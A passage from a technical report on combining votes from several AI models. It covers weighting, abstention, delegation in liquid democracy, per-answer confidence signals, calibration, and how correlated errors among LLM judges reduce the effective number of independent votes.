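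In the group with four weaker members, suppose the designer correctly estimates their accuracy at 70% but misjudges the expert's. Any estimate for the expert between 84.5% and 96.7% gives the group its full accuracy of 91.7%. Below that range, the expert's vote gets too little weight, and the group is only as accurate as it would be under an equal vote, 89.0%. Above it, the expert decides alone and accuracy is 90.0%. A test of 100 questions is about enough here, because the resulting estimate for a 90% member will usually lie between 84% and 96%.

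Ten questions are too few to estimate the weights reliably. There is an 11% chance that at least one of the four weaker members gets all ten right by luck. That member's estimated odds are then 10 to 0, which gives it an infinite weight. Unless another member also has a perfect score, it decides alone, and the group is right only 70% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich derived a correction that, in its simplest form, adds one right and one wrong answer to every member's record. If the expert got nine right and the other three members seven each, the corrected weights are 2.40 for the lucky member, 1.61 for the expert and 0.69 for each of the rest. The group is then right 79.1% of the time, which is better than 70% but still ten percentage points below the equal vote.

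In one of their simulations, five members had competences drawn at random between 0 and 1. The corrected weights did best at every sample size, but they had an advantage because the correction assumed the same distribution of competences that the simulation used. Uncorrected log-odds weights needed about 60 test questions per member to outperform a cruder rule, which weights each member by its estimated competence minus one half. Their mathematical guarantee requires far more data. Ensuring with 95% probability that all five weights in the committee above are within 0.5 of their true values would take about 5,400 test questions for the expert. This bound is cautious, so fewer questions may be enough in practice.

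Poor estimates of competence are a reason to prefer abstention only if they still show which members are guessing. Suppose three members have a competence of 0.8 and four are tossing coins. An equal vote of all seven is right 77.5% of the time. If the four guessers abstain, accuracy rises to 89.6%, which is also the best that log-odds weights could achieve. The designer only needs to sort the members into two groups, which takes much less data than measuring each member's competence. Weighting the three good members by their scores on ten questions could reduce accuracy to 80%, because one with a lucky perfect score could outweigh the other two.

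Leaving the decision to a supposed expert is riskier than weighting the votes. If the expert in the committee with four weaker members is thought to be right 90% of the time but is really right only 80% of the time, the committee's accuracy is 80.0% when the others abstain. Weights based on the mistaken 90% figure give 84.2%, and an equal vote gives 86.3%. Weighting is more accurate than abstention here because the other four members can still overrule the expert when they all agree.

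Abstention has a clearer advantage when a member's knowledge varies between topics or questions. In the earlier group of seven, each member knows the answer a quarter of the time, so all have the same competence over the whole class of questions. Log-odds weighting therefore gives the same result as an equal vote, whereas abstaining when uninformed made the group almost 18 points more accurate. An abstention shows that a member is uninformed about a particular question, which a fixed weight can't reflect. Weights set separately for each question would do just as well, but only if the designer knew which members were informed about it.

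If the designer sees only ballots, or the voting system counts each ballot once, votes can't be weighted, and a member that doubts its answer can reduce its influence only by abstaining. If a member knows who is better informed, even when the designer doesn't, it could delegate its vote to that member.

### Passing a vote to a better-informed member

*Liquid democracy* is a voting system in which people either vote themselves or delegate their vote to someone else, who may delegate it again. As Li and Pournaras (2026) explain in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, each ballot counts once for every voter whose chain of delegations ends with the person who cast it. If a chain runs in a circle or ends with someone who doesn't vote, all the votes in it can be lost. Their own design lets voters name backup delegates and a fallback ballot. In their simulations, this reduced lost votes from 26% to 3%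 when popular delegates failed.

Abstention increases the influence of everyone who still votes, while delegation increases the influence of one chosen member. The difference is large in the committee with four weaker members. If one of them abstains and a coin flip settles ties, accuracy falls from 89.0% to 84.7%. If it delegates to the expert instead, the expert has two votes against three. A correct expert then needs one supporter, and only a united opposition can overturn a wrong one:

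0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.343 = 0.910.

One delegation therefore gives the group most of the benefit of ideal weights. A second would give the expert three of the five votes, so the other two could no longer affect the result and accuracy would fall back to 90%. Each member has the same reason to delegate, but the group is best off if only one does.

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018) proved that no local delegation rule can guarantee both *positive gain* and *no harm*, a result summarised in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025). In the model, voters form a network, err independently and delegate only to more competent neighbours. A rule is *local* if each voter's choice depends only on her own neighbourhood. The *gain* is the probability that the group is right with delegation minus the probability that it is right when everyone votes. A rule has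 positive gain if the gain is above zero in at least some cases. It does no harm if, for any given loss, however small, delegation never reduces the group's probability of being right by more than that amount once the group is large enough.

Delegating to a better-informed neighbour can make the group less accurate. Suppose 1,000 voters, each with a 0.6 chance of being right, are connected only to one central voter with a 0.8 chance. If they all delegate, the group is right 80% of the time, whereas if they all vote, it is almost never wrong. Each voter sees only her one better-informed neighbour, so she cannot tell whether she is the only one delegating or one of a thousand. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) attributes the failure to the fact that voters following local rules cannot detect when a few voters are amassing votes.

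A centrally enforced limit on how many delegations each voter can receive solves the problem. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern et al., 2021), an earlier version of the Berinsky paper, reports that Kahng and co-authors also proved that both properties hold if this limit grows more slowly than √(log n), where n is the number of voters. That is very strict, since √(log n) is only about 2.6 for a thousand voters and 3.7 for a million. Enforcing the limit in politics would require an authority that monitors and redirects people's delegations, but in a committee of models, the program that counts the votes could do it.

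Berinsky and colleagues showed that delegation can also work without a central limit. They replaced the worst case with random behaviour in which anyone can delegate to anyone else. Delegation then does no harm, with high probability, if two conditions hold: the largest number of votes held by one person becomes a negligible share of the total as the group grows, and delegation raises the expected share of correct votes by at least some fixed amount. They proved that three kinds of behaviour meet these conditions:

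- Voters delegate with a fixed probability, to a random person more competent than themselves.
- Less competent voters are more likely to delegate, but choose their delegate entirely at random.
- Voters delegate with a fixed probability and tend to choose more competent people.

The second case is surprising because voters don't need to know anything about one another. Delegation improves the electorate because the people who keep their votes know more on average.

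These guarantees have limited value for a small committee because they apply as the number of voters grows. Delegation also adds little in a large group whose members are on average better than a coin toss, since such a group is almost always right when everyone votes. It helps most when average competence is below one half and delegation raises it above. The proofs also assume independent votes. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) drops that assumption (see "Who should abstain when errors are correlated").

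### Do people delegate well?

Berinsky and colleagues also ran six experiments with 168 people, in groups whose members knew one another. For each topic, such as recognising landmarks, participants either answered eight questions themselves or named someone to answer for them. They later answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare delegating with answering directly. People delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases. Less competent people delegated more often, and more competent people were more likely to receive votes. The researchers found an excessive concentration of votes in only one of 32 cases.

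Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, point out that the groups in those experiments were not significantly more accurate with delegation than when everyone voted. Their own study compares delegation with abstention in small groups. Everyone knows who the experts are and how reliable they are. Each non-expert's competence lies between one half and the experts' level, and she knows her own but not the other non-experts'. If there are at least two non-experts, there is always an equilibrium with delegation that is more accurate than having everyone vote, but the same isn't true of abstention. Neither delegation nor abstention is always better than the other.

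Their first experiment involved 300 people, mostly students. Participants received a hint about which of two boxes held a prize and were told how reliable it was. Experts' hints were right 70% of the time, and non-experts' hints between 50% and 70%. In some rounds non-experts could delegate to a randomly chosen expert, and in others they could abstain. The table shows the theoretical accuracy if people used each option as well as possible, and the share of non-experts who would then use it.

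| Group | Everyone votes | With delegation | Should delegate | With abstention | Should abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 1 expert | 71.7% | 73.1% | 22% | 72.4% | 40% |
| 15 people, 3 experts | 83.2% | 84.3% | 16% | 84.9% | 40% |

Even perfect use of either option would add less than two percentage points. Delegation should also be rarer than abstention. In the group of five, someone whose hint is right 55% of the time should vote rather than delegate to the 70% expert, because the cutoff for delegating is 54.3%.

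In the experiment, people delegated between two and three and a half times as often as they should have, while their abstention rates were close to the prediction. The differences in group accuracy were too small to be statistically significant, so Mooers and colleagues simulated 100,000 repetitions by resampling the participants, and looked only at decisions on which the voting rules disagreed. Having everyone vote was right more often than delegation in 70% of the repetitions for groups of five and 67% for groups of 15. It was right more often than abstention in only 44% of the repetitions for groups of five and 31% for groups of 15.

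People may have been tempted to delegate because the competences were stated as numbers, and 55% looks poor next to 70%. A second experiment, with 550 people online, left out the numbers. Participants watched 300 moving dots for one second and judged whether a small fraction of them was drifting left or right. The "experts" were the fifth of the group with the best recent scores. Participants didn't know exactly how accurate they or the experts were, but those in groups of five still delegated more than twice as often as others abstained.

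Delegation also did worse than in the first experiment. In the simulated repetitions, having everyone vote beat delegation 87% of the time in groups of five, 97% in groups of 15 and 95% in a group of 125. Having everyone vote beat abstention less often, in 58%, 69% and 48% of repetitions for the same group sizes. So abstention helped little in this task, but it was much safer than delegation.

Mooers and colleagues suggest that the option to delegate makes people compare themselves with the expert and forget that others may be delegating too. A model told to hand its vote to any better-informed member could make the same mistake. A program can instead calculate all the delegations together, as Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) did with repeated samples from one language model in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (see "Abstention in voting among models and repeated samples"). But a designer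 who knows how competent the members are well enough to choose the right number of delegations could set the weights of their votes directly.

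## Telling whether a model is informed about a question

A designer needs to know a model's competence over a whole class of questions to decide whether it belongs in the group and how much weight its votes should get. Whether it should abstain on one question depends on the probability that its answer to that question is right. This probability can differ widely from its competence over the class, as it did for the geography model with the common misconception.

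### Learning competence from feedback

Karge's confidence gate is based on competence over the class. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each member starts with a belief about its own competence p, in the form of a Beta distribution, Beta(α, β). The two numbers act as counts of right and wrong answers. Beta(1, 1) treats every competence between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
2. The member answers practice questions and learns each time whether it was right. A right answer adds 1 to α and a wrong one adds 1 to β.
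3. Its confidence is the probability, under this belief, that p exceeds a critical level, usually one half.
4. It votes on the real question only if its confidence exceeds the gate.
5. The answer with more votes among those cast wins, and a tie counts as a failure.

The practice questions don't make members any better at the task. They only show how good each member already is.

The member mentioned earlier, with three right answers and two wrong ones, goes from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(4, 3). With whole-number counts, the probability that p exceeds one half equals the probability of getting at most α − 1 heads in α + β − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Here that means at most three heads in six tosses:

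(1 + 6 + 15 + 20) / 64 = 42/64 = 0.656.

This differs from the member's estimated competence, which averages 4/7, or 57%, under the same belief. With enough practice, a member could be almost certain that its competence exceeds one half even if that competence is only 55%.

Karge simulated groups in which half the members had a competence of 0.35 and the other half 0.75, with 19 practice questions each. With a gate of 0.5 and a starting belief of Beta(1, 1), a member votes if it got more practice questions right than wrong. This gate lets through 99% of the better members and 9% of the worse ones, and in a group of 50 it raises accuracy from about 73% to about 99%. Gated groups did better than ungated ones even when members initially misjudged their own ability, because feedback corrected the error. But accuracy fell when the gate was so strict that it also excluded many of the better members.

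The theorems guarantee much less than this. One gives a minimum accuracy for a group of any size, but that minimum is only 17% for the group of 50. Another proves that accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows if the average competence of all members stays above one half by some fixed margin, and if every member with a competence of at least one half has some minimum chance of passing the gate. The accuracy of a plain majority vote would also approach 1 under the first condition, so the theorem shows only that the gate doesn't prevent this in large groups. Both results assume that members' private answers are independent once the right answers are fixed. Karge tested them only on simulated voters and left language models and correlated errors to later work.

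A gate based on a critical level of one half also doesn't solve the report's opening case. A 60% model that gets 11 of 19 practice questions right has 75% confidence that its competence exceeds one half, so it passes a gate that requires 50% confidence and votes beside the 90% expert. More practice would make it more certain to pass. If both weaker models vote, the group's accuracy is back at 79.2%. Karge's model allows other critical levels, and 0.75 would work here, because the weaker model's confidence would be 4%, while an expert with 17 of 19 right would have 91%. But 0.75 is the right level only because of who else is in the group, and a member's own practice results don't show that.

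The gate can't help when members know different things. In the earlier group of seven, each member's competence over the class is 62.5%, so after enough practice all seven would vote on every question, even when guessing.

### Signals of confidence in one answer

Designers can get evidence about a single answer in several ways. The one that needs the least computation is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer as it wrote them, although many commercial services don't reveal it. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. *Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is, so any model can provide it. A designer can also sample several answers and see how far they agree. *Semantic entropy* does this by grouping answers with the same meaning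 and measuring how widely they spread over the groups. Sampling takes several runs per question and misses mistakes the model makes every time. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Training one requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such signals on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Of the answers withheld based on word probabilities, 59% were wrong, compared with 85% of the same number withheld based on semantic entropy. Measuring agreement between samples was therefore worth the extra computation in this test.

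Stated confidence is often the only measure available for commercial models. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts. The model could answer or decline, and whenever it declined, it was prompted again for its best guess, to check whether it would have been wrong. The paper's own prompt, also called I-CALM, includes a request for a confidence score, a payoff for each outcome (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know") and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The table shows the share of questions answered, followed by the share of those answers that were wrong.

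| Model | Plain question | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | Cutoff on stated confidence | I-CALM prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53.3% wrong | 29%, 22.0% wrong | 56%, 32.3% wrong | 56%, 35.5% wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100%, 44.4% wrong | 70%, 32.5% wrong | 71%, 33.0% wrong | 71%, 32.2% wrong |
| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 68.3% wrong | 0.2%, 12.1% wrong | 45%, 57.1% wrong | 45%, 51.5% wrong |

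The instruction to say "I don't know" had very different effects on the three models. Llama declined almost every question. GPT-5 mini made far fewer errors but also withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right. A cutoff on stated confidence is easier to control because the designer chooses how many answers to let through. The more elaborate I-CALM prompt clearly beat this cutoff only on Llama, the weakest model. Word probabilities were available only for Llama, and a cutoff on them did worst there, with 60.5% of answers wrong.

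Stated confidence ranked answers much better than it estimated their chance of being right. On average, it differed from actual accuracy by 17 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 39 for Gemini and 53 for Llama. Ranking is enough to choose among one model's answers, but a group also has to compare answers from different models, and "90%" can mean something different from each. This also matters when confidence is used to filter repeated samples (see "Abstention in voting among models and repeated samples") or when members show one another their confidence (see "Abstention in debates between models").

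### Chow's rule

A designer who has a reliable probability still needs a cutoff. *Chow's rule*, which goes back to C. K. Chow's work on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases, derives it from the costs of error and silence. Suppose a right answer earns a, a wrong one costs b, and silence earns c. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth giving if p × a − (1 − p) × b > c, that is, if

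p > (b + c) / (a + b).

Under the payoffs in I-CALM, the cutoff is 1.4/2, or 70%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the cutoff is τ. At τ = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85.

Models don't reliably follow this rule when a prompt only tells them the payoffs. In another test by Zong and colleagues, the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100, which raises the cutoff from 70% to 99.4%. The share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong should have dropped sharply, but it went from 41.8% to 42.5%. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model should have stopped answering, yet it still answered 68% of the questions it could get right. When Terven and colleagues put the required confidence, 65% or 85%,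 in the prompt for Qwen3-14B, an open model, it answered 79% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. The program that counts the votes, not the model, should therefore apply the cutoff.

Chow's rule also assumes that the user gets no answer when a model abstains. In a group, this happens only if the group as a whole reaches no decision. A member that abstains leaves the answer to the others, so its cutoff for abstaining depends on how well informed they are, however much an error would harm the user.

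The rule does fit the decision of whether the group should answer at all. In the opening case, suppose the 90% model votes for A and both 60% models vote for B. With two equally likely answers and independent errors, the odds in favour of A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so A has an 80% chance of being right. If one of the 60% models votes for A and the other for B, the chance is 90%. The weaker models' votes can't change which answer wins the weighted vote, but they do change how likely it is to be right. A group with a cutoff of 85% should therefore answer in the second situation but give no decision in the first.

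### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train a model to decline questions it would get wrong. TruthRL, for example, gives the model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues compared it with filters applied to the untrained model and found that 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, almost the same as with semantic entropy. The trained model made fewer errors for the same number of answers, but only because training had also raised its accuracy by a net five percentage points or so.

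That suggests training for accuracy alone and leaving abstention to a separate filter. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a probe as the filter. At the same number of answers, 26.0% were wrong on average, compared with 26.9% for standard TruthRL and about 31% for filters on the untrained model. The small lead over TruthRL came mostly from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B. The stronger argument for a filter is that a designer can make a member vote more or less often by moving the cutoff. When Zhang and colleagues instead retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. The filter does need refitting after training, because training for accuracy sometimes weakened the model's own confidence signals.

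In 12 training runs on Qwen3-14B, Terven and colleagues tested variations in reward and training schedule, but none brought a consistent gain. They had more success with a *selector*, a separate copy of the model trained to judge whether an answer is right. Training three versions of the selector took under two hours in total, compared with almost 24 hours for the 12 runs.

A model may also need to abstain because the question has no answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) studied problems with a missing premise, such as the cost of a phone call whose initial rate is never given. Qwen3-4B often identified the missing premise in its written reasoning, but more than 40% of the time it then made up an assumption and answered anyway. It declined 47% of unanswerable questions. An instruction to abstain when the information was insufficient raised this rate to 75%. Ten training updates on the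 phone problem alone raised the rate to 86% without any instruction, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%.

A committee should treat abstention differently when the question lacks a premise needed to answer it. A member that lacks a fact can leave the question to better-informed members, but no member can supply a missing premise. If only one member detects the gap and it abstains, the others' invented answers decide the vote. A designer can avoid this by making "the question can't be answered" one of the options, so that the member can vote for it instead of abstaining.

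### Cautious and overconfident members

Models differ greatly in how often they guess, partly because the usual tests reward it. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" makes any guess better than admitting ignorance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, to penalise wrong answers but not abstentions. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

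wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

This rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, covered in the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), had a rate of 59%. The rate can also depend on how a model is run. The 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon was at high effort, while the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% at medium effort. A new version can change the rate even more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

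The formula leaves out the questions a model got right, so a model with a high rate can still be right in most of the answers it gives. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, or roughly 57% of those it doesn't get right. But when it answers, it is right about 87% of the time. A model with the same 57% rate that got only 40% of the questions right would be right in just 54% of the answers it gave.

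Models that know the same amount can also differ in how cautious they are. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave correct descriptions in 38.8% of cases. Llama gave wrong descriptions in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often.

If each member decides for itself when to abstain, the group's votes come disproportionately from the models that guess most, even though abstention is meant to leave questions to informed members. On questions that neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Gemini 4 Argon can answer, Astra would vote 59% of the time and Argon 4%, if their overall rates apply. Astra would therefore cast 94% of the votes, and every vote would be wrong.

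A gate on stated confidence has the same weakness. Suppose one model states 65% confidence on a type of question it answers correctly 80% of the time, and another states 95% confidence but is correct only 60% of the time. A gate that requires at least 75% confidence excludes the more accurate model and uses the less accurate one's answer.

A small set of questions with known answers can correct this. The designer asks every member for its best guess and its confidence on each question, even when it would otherwise abstain, and records how often it is right at each level of stated confidence. The stated 65% then becomes 80% and the stated 95% becomes 60%, so the same gate admits the better model. With 100 labelled answers per model at these confidence levels, the typical sampling error is four to five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 80% from 60%. The program can also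 use the corrected figures as weights instead of a gate. The better model's vote would get a log-odds weight of 1.39 and the other's 0.41.

The designer can also use Karge's counting method here by keeping a separate record for each level of stated confidence. Suppose a model gave 20 answers with 95% confidence and 14 were right. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the probability that it is right more than 75% of the time when it states 95% is only 26%. A stated confidence of 95% therefore shouldn't be enough for this model to pass a gate meant for members with more than 75% accuracy.

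Terven and colleagues measured the effect of such a correction. They used P(True) to filter Qwen3-14B's answers to 2,000 trivia questions, with cutoffs of 65% and 85%. Without correction, the filter let through answers to 71% of the questions, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. After they calibrated it on 500 labelled questions, it let through answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong. Calibration raised the average score on their scale from below the score for never answering to above it.

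Calibration corrects overconfidence but doesn't make the signal better at separating right answers from wrong ones. At the 85% cutoff, the calibrated filter let through only two of the 2,000 answers. The selector, trained on 2,000 other labelled questions, let through 21%, of which 11.3% were wrong. Over both cutoffs it let through 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. The automatic grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, including 40 of the 150 responses reviewed from this test and a second one. Correcting these grades barely changed the selector's advantage on the trivia questions.

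The labelled questions also have to resemble the ones the group will face. In the second test, Terven and colleagues applied the same selector, still calibrated on trivia, to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. At the 65% cutoff, at most 35% of its answers should have been wrong, but 45.7% were. Over both cutoffs, the selector scored worse than a system that never answers.

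## Measuring how often models err together

The members' answers to a set of labelled questions show how often each member is right and how often members are wrong together. Accuracies alone can't predict how much voting will improve accuracy, as the council-meeting classifiers showed.

### From answers to correlations

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Every member answers the same labelled questions separately. Members always give their best guess, because abstentions would leave gaps on the hardest questions.
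2. The designer writes down a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. This list is the member's error record.
3. For each pair of members, the designer calculates the correlation between their error records.
4. The average over all pairs is the group's mean error correlation, r.
5. The designer checks how much of this correlation comes from questions that are hard for everyone.

If two members are wrong on shares e₁ and e₂ of the questions, and both are wrong on a share b, their correlation is

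(b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)).

The two geography models with the common misconception are each wrong on 20% of questions and are both wrong on 13%, so the correlation between their errors is (0.13 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.56.

b is worth recording as well as the correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models that are wrong 10% and 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions. At worst, both are wrong on 5%, because the weaker model gets wrong every question the better one does. Even then the correlation is only 0.69, because models with different error rates can't have perfectly matching errors.

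### The effective number of votes

The *effective number of votes* in a group of k members is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula comes from survey sampling. The average of k independent measurements varies less than a single one, by a factor of k. If the measurements are correlated, their average varies more, by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing k by this factor gives the number of independent measurements whose average would be equally steady. For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, that is

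9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, about 2.6 here, so adding more judges with the same correlation would never make the group worth three independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives the exact variance of the group's average error only if all members' errors have the same variance, which usually means that their error rates are equal.

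The effective number describes averages, so it doesn't determine how often a majority is right. Suppose three members are each wrong on 20% of questions, and each pair is wrong together on 10%. The correlation is 0.375, and the effective number is 1.71 votes. If all three are wrong on the same 10% of questions and each is wrong alone on another 10%, the majority is right 90% of the time. But the correlations are the same if each pair is wrong on a separate 10% of questions that the third member gets right. The majority is then wrong on 30% of questions, so it is right 70% of the time, compared with 80% for each member alone.

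Real panels can also be accurate when they are worth few independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, 21 combinations of model and prompt had a mean correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth 1.41 votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker judges was worth 3.83 votes but was right only 91.5% of the time.

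The effective number can rise as decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels on up to a fifth of the comparisons to imitate a subgroup of judges failing together. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, although more majority decisions were wrong.

To predict a group's accuracy, a designer has to model how often exactly one member is wrong, how often exactly two are, and so on. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) did this for juries of repeated votes from one model, by letting the chance of a right answer vary from question to question. On two datasets, the typical prediction was off by less than one percentage point, compared with eight or nine points when votes were assumed to be independent. The paper estimated the correlation from the same votes it was predicting, so predictions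 for new questions would probably be less accurate.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

The nine judges in the worked example come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). They belong to seven model families, with two judges from OpenAI, two from Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each of these three datasets supplied 1,000 questions that 100 people had answered, and the most common human answer counted as right. Kohli also used 1,000 questions from RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

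| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Majority right | Best judge right | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three datasets with human labels, the panel's majority vote fell 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 points short of what independent votes would have achieved. It beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because Kohli used the same labels to pick the best judge and to score it. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so a designer without labels might well have picked the wrong one.

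Unanimity was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been from independent judges. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the questions where the judges disagreed.

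More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered little of the shortfall. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from the votes alone, recovered 11% of the shortfall on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. Weights based on the correlations recovered 21% on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points. The shortfall therefore measures distance from an ideal rather than the accuracy a better formula could gain. Removing a judge sometimes helped more than reweighting. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges raised accuracy slightly (see "Who should abstain when errors are correlated").

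Using models from different companies helped surprisingly little. The three most correlated pairs on MNLI each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). Correlations between models from the same family averaged only 0.047 higher than those between other pairs. When Kohli kept just the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and raising the sampling temperature barely changed the result.

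Questions on which people disagree can't be the main explanation for the correlation, because it was even higher on RewardBench, where the right answers don't depend on a vote among annotators. Some of the measured errors may still be defensible answers to such questions.

### Hard questions or shared mistakes?

Members can err together because a question is hard for every model, or because they share a mistake that a different model would avoid. The two causes are difficult to separate. The geography models' errors have a correlation of 0.56 overall but no correlation within the easy questions or within the hard ones, so difficulty accounts for the whole correlation, but the hard questions are hard only because the models share a misconception.

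One approach is to measure question difficulty using people or models outside the group. Kohli sorted questions by how much human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors among questions with similar disagreement. The shuffling preserves any correlation due to difficulty but removes the rest. The mean correlation on MNLI fell from 0.391 to 0.060, which suggests that questions people find hard explain only a small part of the correlation. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty with weaker open models instead. Adjusting for this difficulty barely changed the correlation between stronger models on RewardBench (from 0.465 to 0.467) and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on a set of safety questions.

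*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how estimating a question's difficulty from the answers of the models under study can hide shared errors. When the researchers did this for 72 models, much of the apparent correlation between them disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But under this method, a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, hardly any correlation was left, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any correlation. They recommend deciding beforehand what should count as difficulty, including varied models and questions, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

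To predict how often a vote will be right, the designer can use the raw correlation between errors without knowing whether the models share a misconception or the questions are too hard for all of them, because a wrong majority counts as an error in either case. The cause matters when deciding what to change, since a different model may fix a shared misconception, but a question that no available model can answer requires more information or no decision.

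Wrong labels are a third possible cause, since they mark every member that answered correctly as wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of 15 small models estimating quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. Reading the questions that every member missed is a quick way to check for wrong labels.

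### Twenty-eight models on approve-or-reject tasks

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, covered many more models. They used 20 open models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters and eight models accessed through online services, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model approved or rejected 1,557 items in four tasks:

- 400 factual claims, each with a piece of evidence that supported or refuted it.
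- 400 solutions to mathematics problems, half with a planted arithmetic error.
- 357 computer programs, 157 of which had a bug that failed an official test.
- 400 answers to questions, some true and some based on popular misconceptions.

Every model voted on every item once at temperature 0, the least random setting, and three times at a higher temperature, for a total of 174,384 votes.

Their measure of correlation differs from Kohli's. They assume that a member approves when a hidden score passes a cutoff, and they estimate the correlation between members' scores. This *latent correlation*, ρ, is usually higher than the correlation between error records. For two members that are each wrong 20% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation between error records of about 0.35, so the two studies found more similar levels of dependence than their headline numbers suggest.

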